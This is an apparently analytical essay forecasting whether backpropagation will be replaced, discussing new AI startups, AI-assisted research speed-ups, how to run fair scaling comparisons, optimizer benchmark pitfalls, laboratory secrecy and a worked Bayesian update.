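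Sara Hooker, who wrote *The Hardware Lottery*, started Adaption Labs with Sudip Roy, a former colleague at Google and Cohere. Their models are meant to learn immediately from users' feedback. Observer describes "gradient-free learning" as one of the ideas the company will explore. That term could cover evolution strategies, which estimate a gradient, as well as methods that adapt a model without changing its weights.

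Hooker told Observer that no leading laboratory would quadruple the size of its model in the following year, and she treats this as a sign that the old approach has reached its limits. But under the Chinchilla rule, a model four times larger needs sixteen times as much compute. Compute is growing 5× a year, so models should grow only about 2.2× a year, and her prediction could come true without any slowdown in scaling.

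LeCun's company, AMI Labs, raised its money in March 2026 without any plan to generate revenue. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, predicted that within six months every company would call itself a world-model company to attract investors.

David Silver, who led DeepMind's research on reinforcement learning from 2013 to 2026, founded Ineffable Intelligence and raised its funding in April. The best evidence for his approach is AlphaZero, which he worked on at DeepMind and which beat the strongest chess program without studying any human games. But chess is easy to simulate and score because it has fixed rules and a clear winner, and most work has neither. AlphaZero also used a neural network trained by backpropagation, so a larger version of the same idea would be a new paradigm that still used backpropagation.

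None of the five seems to have published a comparison showing that its approach needs less data or compute than a well-tuned language model. The funding is evidence that investors see some chance of a large payoff, but it is little help in estimating that chance, because a fund can make money on such bets even if nine out of ten fail.

### Could AI find the replacement?

Every wait in the Lindy table would be shorter if AI systems sped up the search. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its Claude models had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate comes from ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work.

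The speed-up could be fairly small even though AI leads 26% of the work. If that share took no human time, and human time were the only limit, research would run 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. Supervision and waiting for experiments would reduce the gain.

In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its internal capabilities index had risen at a steady rate, and the lab attributed one above-trend model to more compute and organizational investment.

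A few weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, gave a different account. In an interview that The News International covered in late November, he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. AI's contribution may have grown in the meantime, or it may have been offsetting the increasing difficulty of research. In the second case, the index could have stayed steady even though AI was helping, so a steady index doesn't show that AI was no help.

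If the search for new methods ran 1.35 times as fast, the time until there is a 25% chance of a successor to backpropagation would fall from 13 years to about 10. At three times the speed, it would fall to a little over four years. These figures assume that AI helps with new paradigms as much as with other research, which is uncertain. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, told Transformer that an automated AI researcher might invent a solution to continual learning. But he doesn't expect this soon, because he thinks it will be hard for language models to go outside the current paradigm. Others expect fully automated AI researchers within a year or two.

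AI could help find new learning rules because they are easy to test automatically. A program can train a small network with each rule and measure its loss. The largest model that Filipovich and colleagues trained with direct feedback alignment would take about 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train with backpropagation. One percent of the compute in a 10²⁷ FLOP run would be enough for roughly 100,000 runs of that size. Human researchers could not design and analyse that many experiments, but a large team of AI agents might.

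The agents would have to compare scaling exponents as well as single results, and they might still miss a method whose advantages appear only at very large scale. Laboratories could also use the same agents to improve backpropagation, so by the time anyone found a replacement, it would have to outperform an improved version.

### Why laboratories wait

Even a good method can take years to spread if the companies with the most compute don't want to risk it. David Cahn of the venture firm Sequoia argues in *Partnering With Flapping Airplanes* that laboratories focused on compute favour projects that produce results in one or two years over those that take five to ten. He worries that moving talented people from basic research into scaling could delay AGI. His firm has invested in Flapping Airplanes, so he has an interest in this view, but it fits the experience of Tworek, who says he left OpenAI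 after seven years because this kind of fundamental research was no longer possible there.

Caution can make sense when a laboratory is deciding whether to move its next large training run to a new method. Suppose success would multiply its effective compute by ten, and failure would set it back four months. When effective compute grows 15× a year, a tenfold gain is worth ten months, so switching saves time on average only if the chance of success is above 4/14, or 29%. If growth had slowed to 4× a year, the same gain would be worth 20 months and the threshold would fall to 17%. This supports Alexander's view that laboratories will take more risks when scaling slows down.

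But laboratories don't have to start with their largest run. Small tests cost very little, and a series of successful ones could raise the chance of success well above 29% before the laboratory risked anything important. Large companies already do some of this exploratory work. OpenAI, for example, has hired Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the original transformer paper, to study new architectures. Caution therefore explains a delay of a year or two better than it explains why backpropagation has survived for decades.

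The delay in scaling up a new method still matters for near-term forecasts. If it takes eighteen months, the method has to exist by about the end of 2030 to affect the Automated Coder milestone, for which Lifland's median is mid-2032. Under the Lindy rule, the chance of a successor to backpropagation by the end of 2030 is 9% counting from 1986, or 20% counting from 2010. Even a successor that arrived by then might bring the milestone forward by only a few months.

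## What evidence would show that backpropagation is losing its place?

The most convincing evidence would be a scaling comparison, replicated by a second team, in which another method beats well-tuned backpropagation over at least a thousandfold range of compute. No alternative has passed such a test. The 2022 study of direct feedback alignment came closest to this design, and backpropagation performed better.

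### A fair test

Researchers should train backpropagation and the alternative on the same text and score both on the same held-out text. The backpropagation baseline needs a modern optimizer, such as Muon or AdamW, and each method should get the same amount of tuning. Researchers should report total compute as well as elapsed time, because a method can finish sooner while using far more chips.

Measuring the exponents precisely requires a wide range of compute. Suppose a team trains each method at seven budgets between 10¹⁸ and 10²¹ FLOP, and each run's loss varies randomly by about 0.5%. The 95% margin of error on the difference between the two exponents is then about ±0.002. If the seven budgets cover only 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP, the margin is ±0.007.

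This matters a lot when a forecaster extrapolates. Suppose backpropagation has an exponent of 0.05, while a rival has 0.06 but needs three times as much compute to match it at 10²¹ FLOP. The rival loses at every budget in the test. But the curves cross at about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, and in a run of 10²⁷ FLOP the rival's compute multiplier would be 4.2. The wide test would put that multiplier between about 2 and 9. The narrow test would put it anywhere between 0.5 and 33, so the forecaster couldn't even tell which method was better. (Both ranges assume that the curves keep the same shape far beyond the test.)

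The experiment is feasible. A hundred runs at each budget for both methods would take about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, or 0.03% of a 10²⁷ FLOP run. That is roughly 200,000 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip, two and a half times what Chaubard and colleagues used for their forward-only models.

What a forecaster should do with the result depends on how the rival wins:

| Result | Effect on a forecast |
|---|---|
| The same saving in compute at every budget | Dates move earlier once, by 5 months for a 3× saving if effective compute grows 15× a year |
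| A better exponent | Distant milestones move more than near ones |
| The same loss from less text | Similar to a compute saving, but worth more if developers run short of data |
| Equal learning on cheaper hardware | No change until factories can make enough devices, then similar to having more compute |
| Equal learning at equal cost | No change |

### How a twofold gain shrank to 10%

Research on optimizers shows how misleading small or poorly tuned comparisons can be. Many papers have reported that a new optimizer trains language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tested ten of these optimizers against AdamW on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, using one to eight times the Chinchilla amount of data.

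The researchers tuned each optimizer by changing one setting at a time, keeping any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeating until no change did. They did this for six combinations of model size and amount of data. For six more, they retuned only the settings whose best values had shifted with scale. They predicted the best settings for the 1.2-billion-parameter models from the smaller ones, and a full search with AdamW confirmed that the prediction was good.

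To measure a speed-up, they fitted a curve of AdamW's loss against the number of training tokens. If a rival reached some loss with 10 billion tokens and AdamW would have needed 13 billion, the speed-up was 1.3×.

Wen and colleagues found that no rival optimizer beat AdamW by more than 1.4×, measured in training tokens. The best ones, including Muon, managed 1.3× to 1.4× on the smaller models but only about 1.1× at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, their lower loss no longer improved benchmark results. The paper cites earlier work in which optimizers like Muon added less than 10% to the computation per step, so a 1.1× gain in tokens could save almost no compute.

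Most of the missing speed-up came from weak baselines. Several earlier papers had copied their AdamW settings from GPT-3, and changing only the learning rate (the size of each step) made a 100-million-parameter model train up to twice as fast. That matches the gain many of those papers reported for a new optimizer. Using identical settings for both optimizers doesn't make the comparison fair either, because the best settings can differ. Lion, for example, worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6, and AdamW with about 0.1.

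Stopping a comparison early can also make the wrong optimizer look best, because the loss curves sometimes cross as the learning rate falls towards the end of training. The ranking also depends on the amount of data. Muon performed best at up to four times the Chinchilla amount, but two other optimizers, Soap and Kron, did better at eight times.

Even careful studies disagree. A benchmark that Semenov and colleagues published at about the same time ranked Muon below two optimizers that smooth out noise. Wen and colleagues think this is mostly because Semenov's team updated the weights after fewer tokens, which makes each gradient noisier.

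A scaling law fitted to 16 runs predicts that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. But the Chinese lab Moonshot used a version of Muon to train Kimi K2, a far larger model, so the prediction may be wrong. All eleven optimizers use the exact gradient from backpropagation, and researchers still struggle to rank them. Comparing backpropagation with a different learning rule is harder, because the best settings probably differ even more.

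### What outsiders can see

A laboratory would probably try a new method in post-training first. Wen and colleagues note that pretraining took over 95% of the training cost of DeepSeek-V3, so a failed experiment is much cheaper in post-training. Evolution strategies are also already competitive when training on rewards. If a leading developer released a model fine-tuned without backpropagation, forecasters should take notice, but the release would be little evidence about pretraining, where noise is a much bigger problem.

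Hardware orders give earlier warning because new chips take years to design. A developer planning to train without a backward sweep could buy chips with less memory for stored activations. But chips for running finished models can look much the same, and every large developer needs those. So far the money is going into conventional hardware. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that shipments of Google's TPU chips doubled in a single quarter. These purchases are evidence against a move to analog devices, but EGGROLL could run on the same chips.

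In the documents they publish with their models, developers describe training only in general terms. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, summarizes Google's description of that model's training as the usual data and typical methods, run on TPUs with JAX. JAX is a library built around automatic differentiation, so this is consistent with ordinary backpropagation. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* finds no meaningful change in the training section of Anthropic's latest system card. Developers might not mention a switch away from backpropagation in descriptions this vague, even though it would be big news.

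Scaling curves from AI developers would be more useful. In November 2026 OpenAI published how the perplexity of its pretrained models had improved over time and asked other developers to do the same, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*. Outsiders can't tell from dates alone whether the improvement came from a better algorithm or more compute. If developers also gave the training compute for each model, outsiders could see whether the scaling exponent had changed.

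Compute prices are a more indirect sign. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* suggests that they should rise if algorithms improve quickly relative to the supply of chips. A rise could reveal faster algorithmic progress, but not which algorithms were responsible.

### Why a jump in the trend is hard to explain

Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in November 2026. The best score had been rising by 14 points a year since September 2024, and Epoch AI's trend line gives 168 for that week, so the model was about five months ahead. But its score was still just inside the 90% prediction interval, which ran from 164.5 to 174.1. Several models set records each year, so one will occasionally land near the edge by chance.

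OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra shares the top of the index with Fable 5.2. If a secret training method explained Fable 5.2's score, OpenAI would have had to find the same method or something equally good at about the same time. The index also measures only part of what matters. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard expected of an employee.

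METR had much better evidence than the public because it spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. It concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research but called this number very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

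Even if the 80% figure is right, it doesn't show what researchers changed, because it only measures who did the work. AI assistants could have helped researchers clean data, fix bugs, design better reinforcement learning tasks or invent a new learning rule. METR also warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.

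Google, by contrast, attributed the above-trend performance of its model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more compute and investment. So two models can rise above a trend within weeks of each other for quite different reasons, according to their developers.

Forecasters still disagree about an earlier break in the trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight types of curve to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted later results. Progress had sped up on three of the measures, and separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models fitted those three best. But Epoch AI couldn't separate the effects of more reinforcement learning, more compute when answering and written-out reasoning, because developers had started using all three within a few months.

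Even the date of the speedup is uncertain. In an older analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI put the break in April 2024 and found a separate break in METR's time horizons in October 2024. According to the LessWrong post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, the faster trend in time horizons seems to begin around February or March 2024, months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model.

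### How long could a laboratory hide it?

A laboratory that found a much better training method would have good reasons to keep it secret. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative from the public version of its report. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that revealing what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that when an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, jumped ahead of the trend, Anthropic credited human research but withheld the details.

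The public would see the results of a secret method much sooner than the method itself. METR saw data on an internal model that finished training in August or September, and Mowshowitz identifies Fable 5.2 as a variant of it, so the public could see its score within about three months. An explanation of a secret method might take years to emerge, or come out only when another team found the same idea.

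Secrecy also makes the absence of reports weaker evidence that leading laboratories all still use backpropagation. Suppose a forecaster initially gives a 2% chance that at least one of them already pretrains without it. Hearing nothing should lower that estimate to about 0.2% if outsiders would have had a 90% chance of finding out by now, but only to about 1% if they would have had a 50% chance.

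Outside evaluators could narrow this gap without revealing trade secrets by publishing the share of pretraining compute used for backward passes. That share is about two thirds with ordinary backpropagation, and a large fall would be a clear sign of change. Anthropic has committed to embedding outside evaluators, and OpenAI has agreed to some version of the idea, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*.

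### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster starts with a 5% probability that, within five years, the largest pretraining runs will use an alternative to backpropagation for most of their updates. The Lindy rule gives 11% if we count from 1986, but the forecaster chooses a lower number because the known alternatives scale badly and a new one would need time to scale up.

Bayes' rule updates this number by comparing how likely the evidence is in each case:

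new odds = old odds × P(evidence if an alternative will lead) / P(evidence if not).

The first piece of evidence would be a paper reporting that an alternative beats backpropagation on a small model. The forecaster thinks such a paper has a 90% chance of appearing if an alternative is going to lead, and a 60% chance otherwise. The second figure is high because small wins over weak baselines are common, as the optimizer papers show. The paper would therefore multiply the odds that an alternative will lead by 1.5, from 5:95 to 7.5:95, which raises the probability from 5% to about 7%.

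Then two independent teams run the fair test, and both find that the method has a better scaling exponent. If the method will lead, the forecaster puts the chance of this within two years at only 40%, because a laboratory might keep such a result secret. If it won't lead, the chance is still 4%, because the method could scale well in the test but fail at larger scale or be impossible to combine with other improvements.

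| Evidence | Chance if an alternative will lead | Chance if not | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | – | 5% |
| A win on a small model | 90% | 60% | 7% |
| A replicated scaling law | 40% | 4% | 44% |
| Or no such result after two years | 60% | 96% | 5% |

All the inputs are judgements. The same evidence would raise the probability to 23% from a starting point of 2%, or to 65% from the Lindy figure of 11%. With the original starting point, the final probability would be 28% if a replicated scaling law were 8% likely without a successor, instead of 4%. The small win barely changes the probability in any of these cases.

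An above-trend score should matter even less. If a model like Fable 5.2 is only 1.1 times as likely to appear when an alternative is on its way as when none is, seeing one raises the 5% probability to about 5.5%.

A probability of 44% would still move forecast dates only modestly. If effective compute grows 15× a year, a method with the 4.2× multiplier from the fair test above would bring milestones forward by about six months. Multiplying by 44% gives an expected shift of less than three months, which applies only to milestones that come after laboratories have switched.
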